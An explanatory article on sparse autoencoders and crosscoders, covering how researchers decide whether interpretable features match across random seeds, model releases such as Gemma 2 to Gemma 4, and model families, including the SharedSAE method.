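# Do interpretable features differ between model generations, reasoning models and multimodal models?

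## Features, dictionaries and what makes two features the same

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. In language models, much of this research looks for features, which are properties of the text, or of the model's own state, that the model represents internally. A feature can be as simple as "this passage is in French", or it can involve a judgment, such as "this request is harmful". Researchers have mostly catalogued features in one model at a time, so when a developer releases a successor, someone has to decide whether the earlier findings still hold or the features must be found again.

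*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces one practical motive for comparing models to a team at OpenAI in 2018. Programmers review a software update by reading the lines that changed, and one might hope to audit a new model by looking at what changed since the last deployed one. That only works if "unchanged" has a clear meaning. The same problem comes up with reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, and with models that take in images as well as text.

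### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are called activations. The smallest model in Gemma 2, a family of openly released Google models, has 26 layers and uses lists of 2,304 numbers (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, *Gemma 2*, 2024).

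A single entry rarely means anything on its own. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular mixture of entries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as a sum:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + z₃(x)a₃ + …

Here f(x) is the activation vector for input x, each a is the fixed direction of one concept, and each z measures how strongly that concept is present. In their example, the vector for a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon should combine the directions for tennis, each player, England and decisive victory, with z at zero for the thousands of concepts the headline doesn't involve.

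There are far more concepts than entries in the list, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Models seem to use directions that are not quite perpendicular to one another, which is called superposition. For example, only two perpendicular directions fit in a plane, but so do three arrows at 120 degrees to each other. If one arrow is active at strength 1, the readings along the other two are −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. If all three are equally active, they cancel to zero. Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts are active at once. Results from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) support the same conclusion for large numbers of dimensions.

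Peng and colleagues prove a stronger result. If the hypothesis holds exactly, and the inputs cover a rich enough range of concept combinations, then only one economical set of directions fits the activations. Any smaller set must, on some input, use at least twice as many directions at a time. On that view, the question of what a model's features are has a correct answer. They concede that such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against the hypothesis, and some structure doesn't look like single directions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes schemes in which a feature is an angle on a circle or a magnitude. Most methods for comparing models still look for straight lines, so they will miss curved structure or split it into pieces.

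### What a sparse autoencoder does

The standard tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that takes a model's activations apart and puts them back together using only a few parts at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the version that keeps a fixed number of parts:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b, error = ‖x − x̂‖²

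The encoder E scores the activation x against every unit the SAE has, after subtracting an offset b. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D multiplies each surviving score by that unit's direction and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts E, D and b to make the error small over billions of tokens. (An older design has no fixed k. It penalises the sum of the scores, which also shrinks the scores that ought to be large.)

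For example, suppose an activation has three entries, x = (3, 0.5, 2), and an SAE has four units with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The encoder uses the same four directions, and b is zero. The scores are then 3, 0.5, 2 and −1.4. With k = 2, the SAE keeps the scores 3 and 2 and decodes them to (3, 0, 2). The middle entry is off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25.

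Whether an error of 0.25 is small depends on how much the SAE had to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues divide the error by that of a baseline that always guesses the average activation. The explained variance is one minus this fraction. If the average here is zero, the baseline error is 9 + 0.25 + 4 = 13.25, and the SAE explains about 98 percent of the variance. In practice, the figures are averaged over many tokens, and they vary. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, trained small SAEs on a toy model of children's stories and left a little over 14 percent of the variance unexplained.

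High explained variance is limited evidence that an SAE describes a model well. An infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own unit, but it would reveal nothing about the model. The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can also have a large effect on the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4, then replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

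The units of an SAE are called latents, and its dictionary is the full set of latents with their directions. Suvorikova and colleagues use "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the property of the model that the unit may capture. Many researchers, including Lindsey and colleagues, call both features, which only causes problems when comparing models. A latent is an estimate, and it can be wrong in systematic ways. One feature may split across several latents, or a specific latent may absorb part of a general one. For example, a "punctuation" latent may not activate on question marks because a dedicated question-mark latent also captures punctuation, even though the model still represents punctuation there. For this reason, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn against interpreting an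 inactive latent as missing information.

### Labels, probes and steering

The latents in a dictionary come without labels. Researchers usually label a latent by collecting passages on which it fires and asking a language model for a short description. These descriptions tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" received a high automatic score because it covers every case in which the unit fires, even though the unit doesn't fire on most uses of the word. A label is better treated as a hypothesis and tested both on passages where it predicts firing and on passages where it predicts none.

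Unlike a dictionary, a probe starts with a property the researcher picks in advance. The researcher labels some texts for that property and trains a simple classifier to predict it from the activations. Researchers can also use probes to evaluate a dictionary. Gao and colleagues took 61 yes-or-no tasks and, for each, looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. A probe can show that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it.

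Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds some multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. Replacing the activations with an SAE's edited reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. To preserve that part, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes, h′ = h + D(z′ − z), where h is the original activation, D is the SAE's decoder matrix, z is the original latent values and z′ is the edited ones.

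Even a clean intervention can mislead about how a model normally works. The survey describes a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, in which an edited direction mixes two components. One component tracks the concept but has no effect on the output, while the other can drive the output but is normally inactive. Editing the direction lets the first component's signal activate the second, which changes the answer through a route that the unedited model never uses. Successful steering therefore shows what an edit can do, but showing that the model does the same thing without the edit requires further tests.

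### One dictionary for two models

Someone who trains a separate SAE on each of two models gets two unordered lists of latents and has to match them up afterwards. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, trains a single dictionary on both models at once. Feed the same text to both, and call their activations x₁ and x₂:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b), x̂₁ = D₁f + b₁, x̂₂ = D₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each latent has one strength, which the crosscoder computes from both models' activations together, and a separate direction in each model. The training loss is the sum of the two reconstruction errors and a penalty for each latent, equal to its strength times the sum of its two direction lengths. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the first model's activations, this penalty tends to shrink its direction in the second model towards zero.

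The relative decoder norm measures how specific a latent is to one model. It is the length of that model's direction divided by the sum of both models' lengths. A latent with lengths 0.9 and 0.1 gives the first model a share of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, which suggests the latent is exclusive to that model. With lengths 0.5 and 0.5, the share is 0.5, which suggests the latent is shared. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model (the model after pretraining on text but before training as an assistant). The shares fell into three clear clusters, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. They present this work as preliminary, and a crosscoder can make a shared feature look exclusive.

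The ratio compares the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models, but not the angle between them. In the Claude comparison, almost all shared latents pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions had a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the finetuned model uses an old concept in a new way in these cases, though they did not investigate in depth. A ratio near 0.5 therefore doesn't establish that a feature is "the same" in any stronger sense than firing on the same text. The crosscoder builds in this shared firing by giving each latent a single strength for both models.

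### Four senses of "the same feature"

Claims that two models share a feature can mean at least four things, and papers slide between them.

Two features may count as the same if they fire on the same inputs. To test this, researchers run both models over the same text and compare the two latents token by token. Suvorikova and colleagues use mean(hk) / √(mean(h²) · mean(k²)), where h and k are the latents' strengths on each token. A latent that fires at 2, 0, 1, 0 on four tokens and another that fires at 4, 0, 2, 0 score 1, because the score doesn't depend on overall scale. Two latents that never fire together score 0. The tokens must line up between models, so *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared only models with the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

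*A simple map carries one direction to the other.* Within one model, researchers can compare two directions by measuring the angle between them. Different models have unrelated axes, and often different numbers of them. Researchers therefore fit a linear or affine map (linear plus a constant shift) from one model's activations to the other's, a procedure known as stitching, and check where the map sends the direction. Lan and colleagues instead pair latents that fire on the same tokens, then test whether the pairs have similar geometry, for instance whether latents that lie close together in one model also do so in the other. They found high similarity between the middle layers of several models after discarding pairs that fired mostly on punctuation, spaces and the like, and pairs with no top keyword in common. Dropping the punctuation-type pairs raised the scores significantly. The result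 therefore applies to latents that already match well and provides little evidence about the rest.

*The same label fits.* This is the easiest test to run and to pass. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) checked latents whose automatic labels contained the word "coffee". All of them fired on at least one token in a list of coffee terms, but only five fired on "macchiato", and those that fired on "cappuccino" did so only on the fragment "app". Latents with similar labels can differ this much within one model, so matching labels across two models are at best a reason to compare the features more closely.

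*The features have the same causal effect.* Testing this means removing the latent's contribution, or steering with its direction, in each model and comparing how the outputs change. This is the sense that matters for anyone who wants to monitor or control the new model with tools built for the old one, and it takes the most work to check.

For two dictionaries of the same model, Suvorikova and colleagues prove that when latents fire and which direction they point in put no constraint on each other, even if both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly. Two latents can point in exactly the same direction and never fire together, or always fire together and point at right angles. If the output responds linearly to the activations, the similarity between the effects of removing each latent equals their firing similarity times the cosine of the angle between their directions, measured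 after the model has transformed those directions into outputs. Since a cosine never exceeds 1, latents with a firing similarity of 0.3 cannot have an effect similarity above 0.3. Firing similarity is therefore an upper limit on effect similarity, but latents that always fire together can still have dissimilar effects. For a real, nonlinear model, the limit holds only approximately and in a modified form.

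There is less evidence for calling two features the same when they come from different models. A good map between two models does not guarantee that they compute alike. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, and finds that one network's hidden layer may predict another's well even though the two compute different things. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) instead trains a probe on one model, freezes it and applies it to the other, without fitting a map between them. A high score means that the same decision boundary works in both models, which the paper counts as similarity of function. This is a limited sense of function, because the score measures what an outside classifier can decode, and a model may not use all of that information.

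Suppose an old model has a latent that fires on French text, and steering with it makes the model reply in French. Its successor has a latent that fires on exactly the same passages. A fitted map carries the old direction almost perfectly onto the new one, and an automatic labeller labels both "text in French". But when the successor is steered with its latent, it still replies in English. In the new model, a different feature, something like "the user wants a French answer", determines the language of the reply, and later layers use the French-text direction only to process the input. The two latents match in activations, direction and label but not in causal effect, so a language switch built on the old latent would not work in the successor.

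That other feature fires mainly on English sentences, such as requests for a translation, so it and the old latent rarely fire on the same inputs. Steering with it does produce French, so by that test it has the same effect as the old latent. Because they overlap so little, a removal test would show little in common between them. Whether two features have the same effect therefore depends on the intervention used.

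How often matched features differ like this in practice is still a fairly open empirical question. Lamsiyah and colleagues (October 2026) include a test of it among the experiments they propose. Researchers would match features by geometry and firing across training runs, paraphrases and languages, then check whether a match predicts that an intervention's effect persists.

### Why a new release changes too much at once

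Suppose a researcher chooses a definition of "the same feature" and finds that a fifth of the old model's features have no counterpart in the new one. The cause could be the new reasoning training, the image input or just another round of pretraining. It is very hard to tell which from ordinary releases, because developers change all of these at once. Google's Gemma family is a clear and unusually well-documented example.

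The *Gemma 2* report states that its models are not multimodal, but most of their successors are. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes 4B, 12B and 27B models (B stands for billions of parameters) with a separate vision encoder, which turns each image into 256 vectors for the language model to process, and a 1B model without one. Gemma 4, described in the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), adds a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The largest conventional model of each generation compares as follows.

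| | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | text | text and images | text and images |
| Vocabulary | 256,000 tokens | 262,000 tokens | 262,000 tokens |
| Local to global attention layers | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Pretraining data | mostly English text and code | text and images, more languages | web text, code and images |
| Reasoning | training on human preferences | adds rewards for correct maths and working code | adds a thinking mode |

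A local attention layer covers a limited window of recent tokens, while a global one covers the whole text. The table omits some other changes. Gemma 3 27B learned from the predictions of a larger teacher model, whereas Gemma 2 27B was trained from scratch. The context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, grew from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000. The developers also replaced the method that keeps attention scores within bounds. After all these changes, the 27B model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 55.6 to 89.0. If a comparison found a new mathematics feature in Gemma 3, the maths rewards would be the most obvious cause, but the new data or the larger teacher could also have produced it.

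The change of tokenizer also makes features harder to compare, because it removes the shared tokens that Lan and colleagues relied on. Checking whether two latents fire on the same inputs then requires a rule for aligning different pieces of text. It is also unclear which layers to compare, since Lindsey and colleagues point out that when models differ a lot, nobody may know which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other.

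Some pairs of models within the same family make better comparisons, though each has limits. Gemma 3 1B has no vision encoder, so image input cannot explain how it differs from Gemma 2 2B, but the two models still differ in size and in nearly everything else in the table. Running Gemma 4 with its thinking mode on and then off keeps the weights fixed, so it shows how one model behaves in two modes but not what the reasoning training did to its features. A base model and a finetuned version of it come closest to a controlled experiment, since they share an architecture, a tokenizer and most of their training. A gap between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 could also come from the SAEs. Peng and colleagues note that SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn different features, so some of the mismatch would appear even if the model had not changed.

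## Two dictionaries trained on one model

Changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, can change which features it learns, so comparisons between models need a control. A mismatch between the dictionaries of an old model and its successor is evidence of a change only if it is larger than the mismatch between two dictionaries trained on the same model.

### Matching latents

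Two dictionaries of one model share that model's axes, so researchers can pair latents directly by the cosine between their decoder directions. The cosine is 1 when the directions coincide and near 0 when they are unrelated. (Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.15 of zero.)

The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but it can pair several latents with the same one. One-to-one assignment avoids this by choosing the set of pairs with the highest total cosine. Suppose latents A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1, and 0.3 and 0.4 with B2. The nearest-neighbour rule pairs both with B1, and both count as matched at a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, so A2 no longer counts as matched because its cosine is only 0.4. In practice the choice matters little.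 Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got almost the same matched latents from both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

Researchers can also match latents by correlating how strongly they fire on the same texts. This can give different pairs than matching by direction, because latents with similar directions may fire differently.

The threshold matters much more than the assignment rule. Most of this research uses 0.7, an angle of roughly 45 degrees, at which about half of one direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two dictionaries trained on different amounts of data for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The share of latents with a match was 73 percent at a threshold of 0.3, 49 percent at 0.5 and 18 percent at 0.7.

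### Different seeds

The standard reference is Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open research model. They matched latents between the SAEs twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with both cosines at 0.7 or more. By this test, 42 percent of latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 percent.

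Training more dictionaries increased the overlap only slowly. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its firing well, but the latent assigned as its match in the other dictionary fired on characters embedded in longer words. A sensible label is therefore no evidence that a second training run would find the same latent.

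Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2, using enough seeds to estimate how often each latent reappears. For each latent in one anchor SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction within the 0.7 threshold. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of runs, but around half the latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and 8 to 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The 75 percent average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent, because the model, the dictionary size and the matching rule all differ.

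Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable latents and, because unstable latents fire less often, sets of unstable latents four times as large. Deleting the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. The word "substring" also appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable latents, compared with 11 percent for stable ones.

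Using the same seed can also make dictionaries agree more than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed, so matches between those dictionaries may partly reflect the shared seed.

### More data and larger dictionaries

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether dictionaries disagree only because they have had too little training. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a TopK-type SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a match was 2 percent at 5 million tokens, 17 percent at 25 million and 29 percent at 50 million. Even at 5 million tokens, the SAE preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, so two dictionaries can perform nearly equally well with hardly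 any latents in common.

These figures may overstate how well the dictionaries match. Of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, two have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely with different seeds, so the runs probably shared one. More training data seems to reduce the instability without removing it entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

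Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less across seeds, which suggests that SAEs diverge as they grow. But Peng and colleagues found that many of the features in a small dictionary also appear in larger ones. They trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger one. When they matched latents by firing instead of direction, the share was 60 percent for one model and 66 percent for the other.

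Their explanation is that common features enter a dictionary first. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features that rank below the m most common. Peng and colleagues prove that a good enough dictionary with m latents recovers feature i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guaranteed list gets longer without losing earlier members. The proof assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds, that the SAE uses a suitable number of latents per input, and that no feature always appears together with another, though a second version allows for broad features that contain narrower ones.

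Both findings could hold if a larger dictionary keeps the common latents and adds many rare, less reproducible ones, which would lower the percentage that match across seeds. The seed experiments mostly fit this explanation. In GPT-2, unstable latents fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 percent, but Paulo and Belrose also found some orphans that fire often.

Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries on different collections of text, and between 26 and 59 percent of latents matched. Their baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. At most 15 percent of those directions matched, and usually almost none did, so similarity between the texts doesn't explain the overlap by itself.

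### Unstable latents and the space they span

An unstable latent may still represent something real. Two SAEs may divide the same region of activation space differently, just as two sets of axes at different angles can describe every point in the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by taking the main directions spanned by one seed's unstable latents and checking how well they covered another seed's unstable latents. The fit was accurate, even though the individual latents rarely matched.

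This agreement is fairly loose. The unstable latents effectively spread over 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59 percent of an arbitrary direction's squared length.

In a simulation that clarifies the mechanism, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the crowded plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs failed to identify the plane's features individually, even though those features existed. The simulation shows that this can happen, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

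### Instability in the tool

The model stays fixed in all these experiments, so one natural reply is that the instability belongs to the SAE and doesn't count against the model having definite features. Changing the SAE's design does change the result a great deal. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same GPT-2 layer, at 58 to 64 active latents per token:

| SAE design | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
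|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU (learns a firing threshold for each latent) | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK (trains for several values of k at once) | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| ReLU with a penalty on total strength | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |

The penalised design is very stable but reconstructs less. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) identified a more specific cause of disagreement between seeds. In many models, a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one latent, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0, 0). One seed might use (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) at equal strength, and another (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Both pairs sum to a vector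 along the dominant direction, but the cosine between any latent from one seed and any from the other is only 0.36.

Such latents make up about 1 percent of a dictionary, yet deleting one can disrupt the cancellation and make the model's predictions much worse. They therefore dominate rankings of important latents. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run. This seems to contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the stable latents were the important ones. The difference may be partly because Gerasimov and colleagues rescaled the activations before training, since Delisle and Tan find that normalisation can weaken the problem.

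When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, the share stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so the method fixes the ranking but leaves most of the ordinary disagreement between dictionaries unexplained.

Stability alone doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, because a training objective can make every run produce the same arbitrary decomposition. Delisle and Tan also added a penalty on total strength to TopK training in GPT-2, which raised top-50 matching from 6 to 95 percent. The number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction grew from 65 to 1,307 per dictionary, but runs with different seeds now mostly learned the same ones.

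Still, agreement between seeds depends partly on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, and the stable share of features fell sharply. Automatic labels could still score highly on that network, so a check based only on labels might have passed its dictionaries.

### Carrying an edit from one dictionary to another

If removing a latent has a useful effect, a researcher would want removing its match in another dictionary to have the same effect. Li (2026) tested this in two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. For each matched pair, Li removed first one latent and then the other, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change.

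The pass rate was 12 percent at a middle layer of DINOv2, 41 percent at a late layer of SigLIP, and 70 percent at a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions. Between 11 and 41 percent of pairs failed even when their encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7. Li settled on a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 to predict a pass, which is far stricter than the usual criterion.

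Li derives the reason from the error at the edited layer:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the similarity of their firing, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Because c and ρ are multiplied, small mismatches in both can push the error above the limit of 0.25. With r = 1 and both similarities at 0.9, the error is 1 + 1 − 1.62 = 0.38. When applied at the edited layer, this limit wrongly predicted the outcome at the output for at most 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting.

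Li tested whether combinations of latents from the second dictionary could reproduce the effect of a poorly matched latent, as they ought to if unstable latents were only different axes for the same space. The combinations passed for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weak matches in each setting, so sharing a subspace didn't make edits transferable, at least in these encoders. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, so some of the mismatch may come from limited data.

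### Reading a match rate between two models

In an invented example, 40 percent of latents match between dictionaries trained on two different models, and 45 percent match between two dictionaries trained on the first model with different seeds. Since 55 percent of latents fail to match even when the model is the same, the 60 percent that fail to match across models can't all be counted as changed features. The 5-point gap could be a real difference between the models, ordinary variation between seeds, or error from the extra step of matching latents across models. Training dictionaries with several more seeds would show how much the 45 percent varies.

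The two figures also don't show that the models are nearly the same, because a new feature could easily be among the latents that fail to reproduce. A more informative test would be to train dictionaries on the first model with many seeds and keep only the latents that appear in nearly every run. Suppose 30 of every 100 do (again an invented number). If 27 of those 30 have a counterpart in the second model, the other three are good candidates for a real change. If only 15 do, the models probably differ a good deal more than the overall rate suggested.

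The second model needs its own seed test because stability varies between models and layers. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 34 percent of the latents as stable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 68 percent at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B.

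## One dictionary for several model families and for later releases

When a developer releases a new model, interpretability teams mostly train new dictionaries on it and label the latents from scratch, so they don't have to match old latents to new ones. A few recent methods instead keep one labelled dictionary and connect each new model to it.

### New dictionaries for each release

Google's *Gemma Scope* covers Gemma 2, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* has SAEs at three places in every layer, with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 256,000 latents at each place, both at two levels of sparsity. For Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, this comes to 312 SAEs, plus another 312 for the chat version and some larger dictionaries at four selected layers. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team,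 2026) likewise has separate SAEs for each of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with two per layer and 544 in total.

McDougall and colleagues call such suites costly to train compared with probes. According to *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025), training, labelling and validating a dictionary for one new set of activations typically means processing billions of tokens.

Google reused dictionaries within the Gemma 3 generation. For each chat model, McDougall and colleagues started from the SAE of the corresponding pretrained model and finetuned it on conversations, with user prompts from two public datasets and replies from Gemma. They cite earlier Google DeepMind work in which most latents did not need replacing at this step. Because of the common starting point, each chat latent has an obvious counterpart in the pretrained dictionary, and the two are easy to compare. But,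 as with a shared random seed, the common starting point also makes agreement between them weaker evidence that the models share features. A latent may stay the same because changing it would have done little to improve the finetuning objective, even if an SAE trained from scratch would have learned something else.

There seems to be no published latent-by-latent comparison of Gemma 2 with Gemma 3, or of Qwen3 with Qwen3.5, though a brief search could have missed one. The Qwen dictionaries would suit such a comparison well because Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both have activations of 4,096 numbers, and their dictionaries have the same size, sparsity settings and training pipeline. One difference is that the Qwen Team discarded extremely large activations before training, mostly from two of the older models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

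Comparing Gemma Scope with Gemma Scope 2 would be harder, because Google changed both the model and the training recipe. The training for the newer suite penalises latents that fire very often, and an aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. If a latent in a Gemma 2 dictionary fires on 15 percent of tokens, it may be missing from the Gemma 3 dictionary only because of the penalty. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) lists a similar limitation, since its comparisons between SAE families also vary the training data, dictionary size and recipe. The Gemma 3 suite does include several random seeds for one configuration at the selected layers, so a researcher could measure how much the dictionaries differ between seeds there.

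### Matching separate dictionaries afterwards

The closest comparison of successive releases is an older study by Lan and colleagues. They paired latents that fire on the same tokens and then compared their geometry. The models they compared included Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, and Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B.

The main score is SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis). It reduces the decoder directions of each model's paired latents to their main axes, then finds the combinations of axes in the two models that correlate best across the pairs. The score is the average of these correlations. It is compared with the score for random pairings of the same latents, because small groups can score well by chance.

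Lan and colleagues compared layer 12 of Gemma 1 with layer 14 of Gemma 2, scoring how similarly the two models arrange groups of latents that fire on related words. The 105 calendar latents scored 0.54, against 0.07 for random pairings, and the 35 emotion latents scored 0.60 against 0.12. The 21 country latents scored 0.39 against 0.17, a gap that could be chance (p = 0.07). Some families of concepts therefore kept a similar arrangement from one release to the next. But in comparisons of whole dictionaries, typically only about 20 percent of pairs passed the filters.

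The Llama comparison kept 7 percent of latent pairs. The firing of these pairs correlated at 0.66 on average, and their SVCCA score was 0.3. The comparison is a poor test of what changed between the releases, because the Llama 3 model was the chat version and the Llama 3.1 model was not, and the two SAEs differed in size and design. Lan and colleagues also note that a set of pairs with an average firing correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03, so latents that fire together aren't necessarily arranged alike.

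When a latent has no match under this method, the cause may be a difference between the models or between the dictionaries, because separate SAEs differ even when trained on the same model. Training one dictionary on all the models together removes the need for matching.

### How SharedSAE trains one dictionary on four models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single set of 32,768 latents on the base models Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which come from four developers and use four tokenizers. Each latent has a separate direction in each model, as in a crosscoder, but SharedSAE also computes a separate strength for each latent in each model, so a researcher can later run it on one model alone.

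Training requires points at which all four models have processed exactly the same text. To find them, the alignment procedure moves through the four token sequences together, always extending the one that has covered the least text, until all four reach the same point. For example, if one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness", and another splits it into "unhapp" and "iness", their first common boundary is the end of the word. The procedure then pairs the two models' activations at the last token of the word. Ognev and colleagues collected 4 million such positions from English educational web pages.

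The models also have to agree on which latents are active. Each model's encoder scores every latent, and SharedSAE divides each model's list of scores by its length, adds the lists, and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals:

I = TopK(a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖)

Here aₘ is the list of scores for model m, and I is the set of active latents. The division is necessary because typical activation sizes differ by three orders of magnitude between the models. Suppose there are two models, three latents and room for only one active latent. If the scores are (3, 4, 0) and (0, 300, 400), the raw totals are (3, 304, 400), and the third latent is selected although its score in the first model is zero. After the division, the lists are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), the totals are (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), and the second latent is selected because its score is fairly high in both models.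 When Ognev and colleagues left out the division, Gemma 3 accounted for 93 percent of the total. The division affects only the selection. The decoders receive the original scores, so the dictionary keeps information about how strongly each latent fires.

In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four, so that researchers can study one model without running the other three. An early version of the dictionary, trained without these steps, explained 16 percent of Gemma 3's variance when Gemma 3 alone selected the latents. With these steps, the dictionary explained 73 percent.

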